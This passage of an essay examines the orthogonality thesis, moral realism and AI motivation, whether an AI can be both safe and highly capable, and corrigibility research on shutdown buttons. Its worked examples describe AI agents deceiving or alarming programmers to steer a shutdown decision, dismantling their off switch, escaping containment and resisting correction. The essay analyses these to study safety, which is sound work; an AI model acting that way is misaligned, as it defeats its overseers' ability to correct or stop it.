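The symmetry also limits how much the argument should change anyone's moral beliefs. If I think torture is wrong, learning that some possible mind disagrees shouldn't worry me, because I could have worked out that some possible mind would disagree with any belief I hold. For the same reason, learning that some possible mind far more intelligent than I am would agree with me shouldn't reassure me.

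### Mathematics and science

Some readers took Yudkowsky's argument as a refutation of *moral realism*, the view that some moral judgements are literally true. Chris Hallquist wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* to correct them. He had been surprised to find a reader who agreed that no moral argument would convince every mind but thought that some mathematical and scientific arguments would.

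His first example is modus ponens, the basic rule of logic that lets us conclude "B" from "if A then B" and "A". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise asks Achilles to suppose that someone accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, which says that if the first two are true, then the conclusion is true. The doubter can accept this too and still not draw the conclusion. No number of added premises will help, because the doubter lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from them.

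Hallquist also describes minds that expect the future to be unlike the past. If we ask why they keep using a method that has always failed, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their standards is a good reason to expect it to work now. Other minds never learn anything. Suppose a mind is certain that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, each with an independent one in four chance of being red. After drawing three red balls in a row, the mind still gives the next ball a one in four chance of being red. Its calculation is correct given its assumptions, because the colors of the balls it has seen are no evidence about the colors of the rest.

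Nobody concludes from these minds that logic is a matter of taste, or that there is no fact about how old the Earth is. Hallquist argues that the possibility of a mind that no moral argument could persuade is likewise no reason to think that moral facts don't exist. He seems right, but his argument only answers a bad objection to moral realism and gives no reason to believe that moral facts exist.

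A commenter on the post replied that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the strict sense, an argument must convince absolutely anything, including a rock, and no argument can do that. In the looser sense, it must convince any mind that is sufficiently sane and intelligent. The commenter expected all such minds to accept relativity and quantum mechanics eventually, or something close to them, but thought no argument would bring a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser to value life, beauty or justice. People who are troubled by the lack of universal moral arguments usually have the looser sense in mind.

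Another commenter suspected that the argument was circular. If "sane" just means "accepts modus ponens and learns from experience", then all sane minds do so by definition. The answer was that "sane" should mean strongly tending to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. That definition doesn't mention modus ponens, but we expect sane minds to use it because we think minds that don't will make more mistakes.

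We can also restrict the class of minds to those that succeed in practice. A mind could want to avoid falling, believe that one more step will take it over a cliff, and take the step for that reason, but it wouldn't survive long. Minds that can reliably get what they want in a complicated world can hardly do without the basic rules of logic and of learning from experience, so within this class, arguments that rest on those rules become compelling again.

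This test misses some errors. Hallquist points out that a mind could do well in general and still be impossible to persuade on one question, such as the age of the Earth. It could even benefit from a false belief, if everyone around it rewarded it for holding that belief. The more often a belief affects whether a mind gets what it wants, the more pressure the mind is under to get that belief right.

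A paperclip maximiser has a strong incentive to get physics right and, if it lives among people, to predict their moral reactions. It also has an incentive to keep its promises when breaking them would hinder its goal. But none of this requires it to judge that breaking promises is wrong, or to keep a promise it could safely break. Considering only functioning minds restores universal arguments for logic and much of science, but so far none for morality.

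One commenter asked whether a paperclip maximiser that fails to reach true conclusions about morality should count as insufficiently sane. The reply was that the maximiser, nicknamed "Clippy", knows what is moral and doesn't care. Another reader objected that this depends on what "morality" means. Suppose all humans spoke one language, called it "the Language", and then met aliens who communicated with different sounds. The aliens have the Language if the word means any system of that kind, but not if it means the human one in particular. Likewise, if "morality" means what humans value, Clippy knows what is moral and is indifferent to it, but if it means values in general, Clippy has its own morality, which is about paperclips.

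The disagreement over the word makes little difference to safety, because on either reading Clippy can predict our verdicts and they don't influence its final goal. The disagreement matters more to whether Clippy is mistaken. If Clippy says "making paperclips is what I value", it is describing itself correctly. If it says "everyone ought to make paperclips", a moral realist will think it has said something false, much as a creationist has.

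### Does acting for a purpose commit a mind to respecting others?

Some philosophers think that an amoral agent contradicts itself. The best-known attempt to prove this is by Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The computer scientist András Kornai has applied the argument to AI. According to Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, it runs roughly as follows, with some intermediate steps left out:

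1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
5. I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. Other agents who act for purposes have a right to theirs.
7. Every such agent has a right to its freedom and well-being.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the result as an improved version of the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us. Unlike the golden rule, the result is said to follow merely from being an agent.

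The paperclip maximiser can accept steps 1 to 4. It acts in order to make paperclips, ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and won't make many if someone locks it up or takes it apart. But it doesn't have to accept step 5, because claiming a right to something means claiming that others ought not to take it away. The maximiser needs its freedom, but it doesn't have to think that anyone ought to respect that freedom. It could just plan to stop anyone who interferes. Since it claims no right for itself, it can refuse to recognise ours without being inconsistent.

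Gewirth anticipated this reply. Kornai reports that he took particular care to answer people who say that there are no rights and people who say that they alone have them. The full argument takes 380 pages, so no one can refute it in a summary. But many philosophers remain unconvinced. Kornai quotes one critic, Nielsen, who thinks that the argument "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find out where. Another, Bond, complains that Gewirth turns wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replies that this may well be right and is exactly what he hopes to show, because more competent AIs would then restrain the wicked ones.

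Kornai claims that if the argument can be shown to be error-free, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI with enough reasoning ability to understand it. He compares it to the mathematical theorem that a square with the same area as a given circle cannot be constructed using only a ruler and compass. No AI can get around that theorem, whatever its goals or intelligence, and he would like ethics to constrain AI just as firmly.

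An AI can't square the circle even if it doesn't believe the theorem, but it can violate someone's rights if it doesn't believe Gewirth's argument. The argument shows at most that such an AI is inconsistent. Kornai is aware of this. He describes the pain of contradiction as "relatively mild" and observes that people live in contradiction all the time, for instance when they eat cheesecake that they know they shouldn't. He also cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind the label "irrational" can happily keep his beliefs.

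Even an AI that accepted the conclusion might not apply it to us, because it would first have to recognise humans as agents who act for purposes. People have often denied the rights of their enemies by declaring them less than human, and few of us worry about the purposes of a goldfish. Kornai suggests making the ability to recognise agents a deep part of AI systems, or trying to prove that any rational agent should give itself this ability, but he admits that it isn't clear how such a proof would go.

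His answer to AIs that refuse to listen to reason is more speculative. He hopes for a theorem showing that no system of logic can outperform the one used in Gewirth's proof unless it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. AIs that respected others would then have an evolutionary advantage over those that didn't, and could keep them in check. Without that theorem, he says, formalising the argument amounts to studying how to design AIs that will voluntarily submit to ethical reasoning. That would still be useful, but it would apply to only some minds.

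Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument so that a computer could check it, and they present this as a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. Such a check can show that the conclusion follows from the formalised premises, but not that a paperclip maximiser would have to accept those premises or would act on the conclusion.

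Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori come close to conceding the point about action in a later paper, *Safety without alignment* (2023). They consider AI systems that have one part for logical deduction and another that pursues goals by continuous optimisation. They ask which part should be in charge, and connect this to David Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. In humans the passions often win. For example, a person can't commit suicide by holding their breath, because a more primitive part of the brain takes over. Kornai and colleagues think that ethical behaviour may require deduction to override the passions, and they propose to test different arrangements in an environment where the AI can only prove theorems. If designers choose which part is in charge, a mind could follow Gewirth's whole argument and still act on its passions.

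### Would a highly intelligent mind follow moral truth?

Moral realists have a simpler reason to expect good behaviour from intelligent machines. If moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to discover them, as it would mathematical truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that on this assumption there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on moral values. It adds that an AI that was a real moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would have to disobey its designers if they asked for something wrong.

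Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths, whatever anyone wants. But a mind can know some truths, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers, without being motivated to act on them. To rule out an intelligent but amoral mind, a realist must therefore also claim that no mind can make a moral judgement without having some motivation to act on it.

Philosophers call this further premise *motivational internalism*. Bromwich (2013) states it as the claim that, necessarily, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it. *Externalists* deny that the connection is necessary. According to Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, they hold that a moral judgement motivates a person only if that person also has a relevant desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

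Everyday experience offers internalists some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise rather than help a stranger, and is motivated to keep it. If she changes her mind about which is right, her motivation usually changes too. Externalists point to the *amoralist*, who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them, and Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as the standard real-life cases. Internalists tend to reply that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes this exchange as a fixed pattern in the debate, with externalists insisting that we can conceive of someone who makes a moral judgement without being motivated by it.

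An internalist can say that the paperclip maximiser never judges anything to be wrong and only predicts that we will. This reply leaves the maximiser possible, since internalism applies only to minds that make moral judgements. A realist who wants to rule it out must therefore also show that high intelligence forces a mind to make moral judgements, and to make them correctly. This is harder to show for morality than for arithmetic, because a mind that gets its sums wrong will eventually contradict itself, while it's not obvious that a mind that values only paperclips ever has to.

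Motivation also has to be strong enough. An AI might care about morality a little and about something else much more. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that assigns a weight of 0.2 to whether an act is morally permissible and 0.8 to how efficiently it uses resources. Suppose that returning the borrowed wire scores 1 for morality and 0.5 for efficiency, while keeping it scores 0 and 1. The totals are

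return the wire: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

keep the wire: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

This AI has a moral motive, as internalism requires, but it still keeps the wire. Plato, as J. L. Mackie read him, thought that anyone who truly saw the good would pursue it over every other inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this view, and that realists need not accept it. Realists can accept that a person might recognize a moral fact but not act on it, because of weakness of will or some more permanent feature of their motivation.

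### Orthogonality without Hume

Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, this helps to defend the orthogonality thesis against the moral realist. However many moral truths an AI learned, it would only be gaining beliefs, and would still need a desire before it acted on them. But a number of prominent philosophers reject Hume's theory. Some think that believing it is right to keep a promise can motivate a person directly, and others think the belief produces a new desire, which then motivates the person.

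Bostrom therefore tries not to depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent could have another desire strong enough to override them, as in the example of the wire. Or an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom's third possibility is the alien system mentioned earlier, which has no beliefs or desires at all.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the most demanding kind of moral realism, which holds that anyone who fully understands the moral facts must act on them. Full understanding might require some faculty beyond skill at prediction and planning, and an agent could lack that faculty while being very good at achieving its goals. Bostrom has a reason for using "intelligence" in this narrow sense, though it may seem to settle the question by definition. If we want to know what a powerful system will do to the world,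 its skill at achieving its goals matters more than whether it deserves to be called rational.

All of these are ways the thesis *could* survive, and a LessWrong post called *the domain of orthogonality* argues that they leave it with less room than Bostrom suggests. A blind spot makes an agent worse at some goals. If Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays wanted to minimise the suffering in his whole life, he would plan very badly, because he would move a great deal of pain to Tuesdays. The post then asks what a blind spot about morality would do to an AI that had to deal with people. It suggests that harmful superintelligence would be impossible if three things were true:

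1. There are moral truths, and grasping them motivates a mind to follow them.
2. No system can predict human behaviour accurately without grasping those truths.
3. A superintelligence that wanted to do something harmful to people would have to predict their behaviour in order to succeed.

An AI planning to turn the world into paperclips would expect us to resist. It would have to understand us to outwit us. By understanding us it would learn what is right, and learning this would lead it to give up the plan.

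The post lists several possible weak points in its argument. There may be no moral truths that motivate those who know them, or implicit knowledge of such truths may not be enough to motivate. An AI might also not need to predict people if its plan was too subtle or remote for them to notice, or if it was already so powerful that their reactions made no difference.

Another problem with premise 2 is that predicting people requires knowing what they *believe* is right. A historian can predict what a medieval astronomer would say about the Sun by learning what medieval astronomers believed, without agreeing that it goes round the Earth. Similarly, if people keep promises because they think they ought to, an AI can predict this from their opinions, whether or not those opinions are true. The premise would be more plausible if nobody could fully understand a moral opinion without coming to share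 it, but few people would say that about their opponents' moral opinions.

### Moral minds can be dangerous

Even if all highly intelligent minds did act on their moral judgements, people might not be safe around them. D'Alessandro argues that an AI can be either moral or safe without being both. A dishonest and abusive chatbot could be quite safe if its only users were a few researchers who knew not to take its insults seriously. Conversely, an AI that sincerely wanted the best overall consequences might sacrifice many human test subjects for a greater benefit. Despite his faith in ethical reasoning, Kornai can imagine advanced AIs concluding that the morally best course is to wipe out all of humanity except for one family, as in the story of Noah, and start again.

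The promise keeper is not safe either. It regards keeping promises as moral, but it may regard nothing else as moral. If it has promised to help someone release a deadly virus, it will help, whereas the paperclip maximiser might well refuse because the epidemic would interrupt the supply of steel.

D'Alessandro thinks that when the possible harm is catastrophic, we should prefer a reliably safe AI to an impeccably moral one. One could object that we would have no right to complain about any harm done by an AI that followed the true morality, because the harm would be justified. He replies that we could rarely be confident that an AI had the right principles and was applying them correctly. If an AI that we had tried to make moral told us that humanity ought to end, suspecting a fault in the AI would be at least as reasonable as doubting our own judgement. He adds that we can usually undo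 an unnecessary safety measure, but not an extinction.

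## Whether one mind can be both safe and more capable than people

D'Alessandro's preference for a reliably safe AI assumes that such an AI can exist. In a trivial sense it can, since a mind that never does anything causes no catastrophe. Some possible minds are probably far more capable than we are. But the safe minds may not be the capable ones, and hopeful uses of the argument from possible minds work only if a single mind can be both.

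A mind that does nothing is safe but useless, so the question is whether the most capable safe design can do more than people can. For narrow skills the answer is already yes, because chess programs beat every human player and harm nobody. The dispute is about AI that outdoes people at most things, including planning, research and persuasion, which are also the skills that would let an AI do the most damage.

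The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a mind can be both safe and more capable than people, because the goals that keep people safe may be among its exceptions. We need an argument about safety in particular.

### What "possible in principle" means

People who call safe AI possible in principle may mean any of three things. A design is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. It is *physically possible* if matter in our universe could be arranged that way. It is *reachable* if people could bring it about, starting from now.

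A table that gives the best reply to every possible page of text is logically possible but not physically possible. With 2,000 characters to a page and 30 characters to choose from, it would need about 10^2954 rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Something can also be physically possible but unreachable. A participant in an online discussion of the phrase gave a whimsical example in which people could have made AI safe only if Abraham Lincoln had lived past 1865. Safe AI would then be possible in principle, but we could not achieve it.

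"Safe" is similarly ambiguous. Participants in the same discussion mentioned six meanings of "alignment", the usual word for making an AI's behaviour match what people want. These ranged from preventing an AI takeover to producing good outcomes for society in the long run. One participant proposed, as a minimum nearly everyone could accept, that the AI should very probably not cause human extinction, even as it changes over time.

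Even this minimum needs a time limit. If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance that people survive T years is

(1 − r)^T

With r at one in a million, people have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten million. So almost nothing, including a world without AI, can meet a demand for permanent safety. The argument below is more interesting because its defenders are concerned with decades or centuries.

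### An argument that control must fail

Some people believe that no advanced AI could stay safe for long. Their most developed argument concerns machines that maintain themselves, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that no longer depends on people must run the mines, chemical works and factories that make its replacement parts.
2. New parts and new code vary, and some variants happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them to last or spread.
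3. These variants become more common, as in natural selection.
4. The conditions that suit them are not the ones that suit us. Computer chips, for example, need no oxygen and tolerate a wider range of temperatures than human bodies.
5. The AI cannot track all the side effects of its own parts, so it cannot stop the process.
6. The environment therefore changes until people can no longer live in it.

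One proponent has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. In defence of step 5, proponents point out that monitoring the effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own. Checking also takes time, and in a chaotic system a small effect can grow large before the check is finished.

A critic replied that an AI that cared about people would notice this danger as easily as we can, and could design a successor with enough error correction to prevent any drift. This is a strong reply for simple copying errors. If the AI stores three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one in a million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. But the proponents answered that error correction restores a pattern someone has already judged to be right. The AI can't use it to find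 out whether a new and perfectly copied piece of code will have harmful effects.

That answer has some force against an AI that keeps learning and redesigning itself. But step 5 still goes too quickly from "cannot track every effect" to "cannot prevent this one". A refrigerator keeps milk cold without tracking the molecules in it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep us alive would have to notice falling oxygen levels and respond in time, but it wouldn't have to follow every consequence of every circuit. The proponents agree that what matters is whether an AI could have at least as much control as it would need. Their version for general readers leaves out the formal reasoning and doesn't estimate how much control an AI could have or how much it would need.

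The argument also applies only to an AI that runs its own supply chain. If people make an AI's hardware and retire it after ten years, step 1 is false. The claim that safe AI is impossible has to hold for every design, including those that no company would choose. A proponent could reply that companies will automate every stage of production because it is profitable, and perhaps they will, but that would not show that every possible design is unsafe.

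### A table that lists the right actions

On the other side, a defender of safe AI has offered a proof that it is possible, without saying how to build it:

1. The number of outcomes that anyone could bring about is finite, because the instructions for bringing one about contain a limited amount of information.
2. At least one of these outcomes is as good as any of the others.
3. Some table, listing what to do after each possible series of observations, leads to that outcome.
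4. A computer program can consist of such a table, so there is a program that brings about the best achievable outcome.

Critics objected that the table may not be a superintelligence. A list of forty chess moves would beat the world champion if it happened to fit the champion's replies, but the list can't play chess. The proof's author answered that anything that achieves the best possible outcome should count as superintelligent, and asked what more anyone could want from it. One critic parodied this by arguing that if we achieve the best possible outcome by some method, and call that method "a superintelligence", then a superintelligence can achieve the best possible outcome.

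The critic is right. People who doubt that AI can be safe doubt that a machine much more intelligent than people can avoid disaster. If it can't, the best achievable outcome is one without such machines, and the table that produces that outcome might do hardly anything. The proof selects a table by its outcome and doesn't show where that table ranks in capability.

Another objection was that safety is a property of an unending process, while the proof covers only a final state. The author replied that the same reasoning works for processes. This is correct for any fixed length of time, because his assumptions also make the number of possible histories of that length finite. The reply doesn't answer the parody, though, because a history can be good without containing a superintelligence.

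The table also differs from any machine that could be built. If the world has N possible states, there are 2^N ways to assign a "yes" or "no" to each of them (eight for three states), so there are always more such functions than states in which a machine could embody them. Another critic pointed out that a real computer gives off heat and takes time to answer, so it affects the world by running as well as through its answers. The author replied that his proof concerned a mathematical object, and that a compact approximation of the table would produce less heat than a team of human advisers. That may be so, but the proof gives no reason to think that an approximation small enough to build would still be safe.

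The exchange did produce a better argument. One critic maintained that a superintelligence would have to improve itself, whatever the consequences. The author answered that a mind better than ten billion people at everything must also be better at holding back. On reflection, the critic accepted that a very capable AI could avoid causing a catastrophe by choosing not to act. Capability is what a mind could do if it tried, so a mind that rarely tries can be both safe and capable, just as a champion boxer can go through life without hitting anyone outside the ring. This makes the combination look coherent, but it assumes that the AI would keep choosing restraint, and we still need to know what could make it do so.

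### People and copies of people

Doubters sometimes compare the search for safe AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out. Others compare it to the attempt to fly, which birds had always shown was possible for something heavier than air. People might be similar evidence that safe AI is possible, because many of them are highly intelligent and also care about others.

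Kind people are weaker evidence that safe advanced AI is possible than birds were that flight is possible, however. Most people have little power over everyone else and live among others who can stop them, so we can infer little from a kind person's record about what a copy of that person would do with control of an army. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) also accepts that our own minds prove that general intelligence is possible, but argues that minds and political communities are always internally divided and unite only for narrow purposes, against outside resistance. If that is true of all minds, an AI that started with good values might not keep acting on them.

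One argument tries to construct a superintelligence from machine copies of people. It assumes that AI could pass a very demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by what it communicates. For every person there would be a machine that no combination of people and computers could tell apart from that person, even using 10^35 computing operations. We then imagine replacing the people who run the world with these machines one at a time, starting with, say, the president of the United States. If a replacement made a measurable difference to events, the rest of the world would serve as a test for telling the machine from the person. The assumption rules out any such test, so we can continue until machines hold every position of power and the world turns out as it would have under human government.

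But small differences could add up. Suppose each replacement can change the probability of some outcome by one in a million without anybody detecting it. Ten thousand replacements could change the probability by up to one per cent, which might be acceptable. Eight billion could change it from zero to one. To keep the total change below one per cent after eight billion replacements, each would have to make a difference of about one in a trillion or less. Assuming that is far stronger than assuming a machine can fool a panel of judges.

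The machines in this argument are also only as safe as the people they replace. If human leaders were going to start a nuclear war, so would their copies. The argument's author reasonably answers that anyone who wants to stop AI development would also leave the future to human leaders. He adds a second version, in which we choose a standard for judging outcomes, imagine the team of up to ten billion possible humans who would do best by that standard, and replace them with machines.

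Such a system would be more capable than any one person, as a large company or a university is, but by the terms of the argument it would be no more capable than the best human team. The natural way to make it more capable is to run the copies faster. At a thousand times human speed, a team could do a century's thinking in about five weeks. But the Turing test compared copies and people at the same speed. To a copy running a thousand times faster, someone who takes ten minutes to answer a question seems to take a week. No human has ever lived that way, so we can't infer from how people behave that the copy would remain patient, sane or well disposed towards us.

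Even so, copies of decent people, working at roughly human speed and watching one another, look like the best candidates for a mind or group of minds that is both safe and somewhat more capable than we are. Part of the argument is that people have worked throughout history on how to arrange human-like minds into an effective organisation. Their results have been mixed, but some of those organisations have been both powerful and fairly harmless.

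### What safety means when the gap is very large

Copies of people would at least share our concepts, but a far more intelligent mind might have options that we could not describe. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests and tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve them.

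In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study the world and have no idea what to do when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second, they get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the ants' nests. The next three describe different restrictions on humans who do study the world:

- They may learn about disease in their free time but may not act on it for the ants, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing.
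- They may only give the ants information, and infection is impossible to explain to an ant.
- They may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its nest but can't use a fungicide.

In the sixth memoir, the humans are free to do anything except change the ants' way of life, and they fill the galaxy with scientists who work to protect a single species on Earth. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood physics. The narrator's job is to help accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, because the Council thinks the ants would enjoy watching other colonies develop quickly.

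Conitzer concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory way for ants to align humans. He assumes that each kind of alignment is achievable and asks only whether it would be desirable, so the memoirs aren't evidence that safe superintelligence is possible. But they help to separate two standards, being safe and doing what the ants would want. In most of the memoirs, a fungus kills the ants and the humans merely fail to prevent it, so the humans are safe in this report's sense. They do much worse by the second standard, because it's unclear what an ant would want in a situation it can't conceive of. Unlike that standard, "Do not wipe out the ants" remains a fairly clear instruction however intelligent the humans become.

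Conitzer suspects that many people who work on alignment have a less capable sort of AI in mind. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. Or it might outdo us through speed and scale without understanding anything that we couldn't. A team of human copies would fit either description. With this sort of AI, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, given enough effort and help. Conitzer doesn't regard the harder case of a more capable AI as hopeless either, but he thinks it will require grappling with some of the hardest problems in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts.

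### An AI that lets people switch it off

We could try to describe a safe mind directly, starting with a single safety property. The most studied one is willingness to be switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An intelligent AI could prevent this by gaining control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

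Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small mathematical problem. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They gave their imaginary AI a shutdown button and asked for a utility function that would make it do five things:

1. Shut down when someone presses the button.
2. Make no attempt to prevent the press.
3. Make no attempt to cause the press.
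4. Create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The obvious plan is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But the AI will then prefer whichever case is worth more to it and will try to steer events that way. Utility indifference adds a correction θ to the value of shutdown so that the two cases are worth the same:

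U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ if somebody presses it

θ = (expected value of normal operation) − (expected value of shutdown)

Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the AI and shutdown is worth 2. The correction is then 8. Suppose also that the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button if the AI leaves them alone. It could deceive them, which would reduce the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90 per cent. Either trick takes effort and lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9. The AI's expected utility is:

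| Correction | Value of shutdown | Leave them alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 22 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 20.7 |

With no correction, the AI deceives the programmers. With a correction of 20, it alarms them so that they will shut it down. It leaves them alone only when the correction is 8. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, any such trick becomes attractive if shutdown is worth too little or too much to the AI. They consider making it worth too much potentially very dangerous, because an AI that wanted to be shut down might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press the button.

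The construction shows how a capable agent could have no motive to fight over a button, at least in a simple model. But an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the button either. If the AI in the example could raise the value of its normal work from 10 to 10.1 by using the button's parts for something else, it would take the button apart. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes this objection to a simple version of utility indifference, and finds that this version also fails to make an AI preserve the shutdown mechanism in other agents it creates. The simple version falls short of the goal in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which is an AI that wants to keep its switch even when it can modify itself.

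Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, likewise reports that the 2015 designs fail the fourth requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain that they fail because an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for a possible shutdown command. They prove that utility indifference can work under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent always remains able to obey, whatever it has done before. An AI that has created a thousand helpers with no off switch may not meet that condition. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

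Other proposals don't rely on indifference. *Absolutist AI* (2023) regards the balancing that indifference requires as nearly impossible and suggests giving the AI duties not to interfere with the button and to comply if it is pressed, even though the AI would prefer that nobody pressed it. The paper concedes that such an AI would have a motive to look for loopholes. Soares and colleagues had warned against something close to this when discussing penalties for bad behaviour, writing that one shouldn't fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

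Another approach makes the AI unsure of its own goal. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *off-switch game*, an AI wants to help a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the person. Carrying it out at once has an expected value of −1, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the plan's value, waiting for their decision has an expected value of 2, because they will stop the plan only when it is bad. The AI therefore has a reason to keep its off switch.

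This reason weakens as the AI comes to know more than the person. Suppose the AI becomes 90 per cent sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in five. Acting at once is now worth 3 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6), while waiting is worth 2.76 (0.9 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 6). Milli and colleagues found the same trade-off between obedience and results, as *The Veto Variable* explains. The approach also requires the AI to be trying to help. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose programmers have told it to maximise how satisfied people feel. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

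### How far the later proofs go

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 make stronger claims. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing any goal into one that accepts correction. Its single-agent version meets every requirement on the 2015 list except the fourth, and an extension deals with agents that the AI creates. If the method works as described, it would be important for the argument from possible minds, because corrigibility wouldn't depend on finding a special goal.

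*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the problem by requiring only that an AI respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing shutdown, since we might well want an AI to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe. This seems sensible, and a narrower requirement is easier to satisfy, but designers must still specify the right circumstances.

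*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. The AI sits in an inner box inside a stronger outer box, and the shutdown button is between the two. An AI that can escape the inner box does so and presses the button. The developers take this as a warning and build nothing more powerful. The paper gives an informal proof that they will never create a dangerous AI this way. The proof assumes that every dangerous AI would come after a weaker one that could escape the inner box but not cause harm, and that the developers always test such an AI first and heed the warning. Even if these strong assumptions hold, the theorem achieves safety by keeping AI below the dangerous level, so it gives no example of an AI that has dangerous abilities and is still safe.

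The most ambitious attempt is *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). Nayebi first proves that, for agents that maximise a single stream of reward, no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where three conditions hold: the agent gets no reward once it is off, it can tamper with its reward so that it receives more than twice the normal maximum forever, and it gets some reward even in states that people would consider catastrophic.

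Nayebi therefore gives the agent five scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. The agent waits, because acting without approval would change its score for waiting from +43 to −43, a loss of 86 points, and gain at most 85 elsewhere: 44 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. It can't gain anything for keeping the switch usable, because waiting already earns full marks for that.

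Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy under such a scheme meets every applicable requirement. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. These theorems concern agents that choose the best or nearly best policy, so they assume high capability, much as AIXI does. That makes them the closest thing we have to a proof that one mind can be both highly capable and corrigible.

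The theorems depend on how well the model fits the world. In the one-decision case with learned scores, the agent's estimate of its total score has to be accurate to within a small error in every possible situation. An AI more capable than people could bring about situations that nobody thought to include in its training. Nayebi accepts that the accuracy of the learned scores is the main problem left, and describes it as an ordinary one for machine learning. It may be harder than that, since a powerful planner will tend to find the places where its estimate is too high. (Whether anyone could check that a given AI fits the model is a separate difficulty.)

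Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not be beneficial. An AI can wait for permission, tell no lies and still carry out a harmful plan that somebody has approved. To guarantee that people benefit on average, he has to assume that the person in charge switches the AI off whenever the available information implies that its plan is worse than doing nothing. A manager could probably do this most of the time for a team of human copies, but Conitzer's ants could not judge a plan that involved fungicide.

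## Why "some minds" does not give "most minds"

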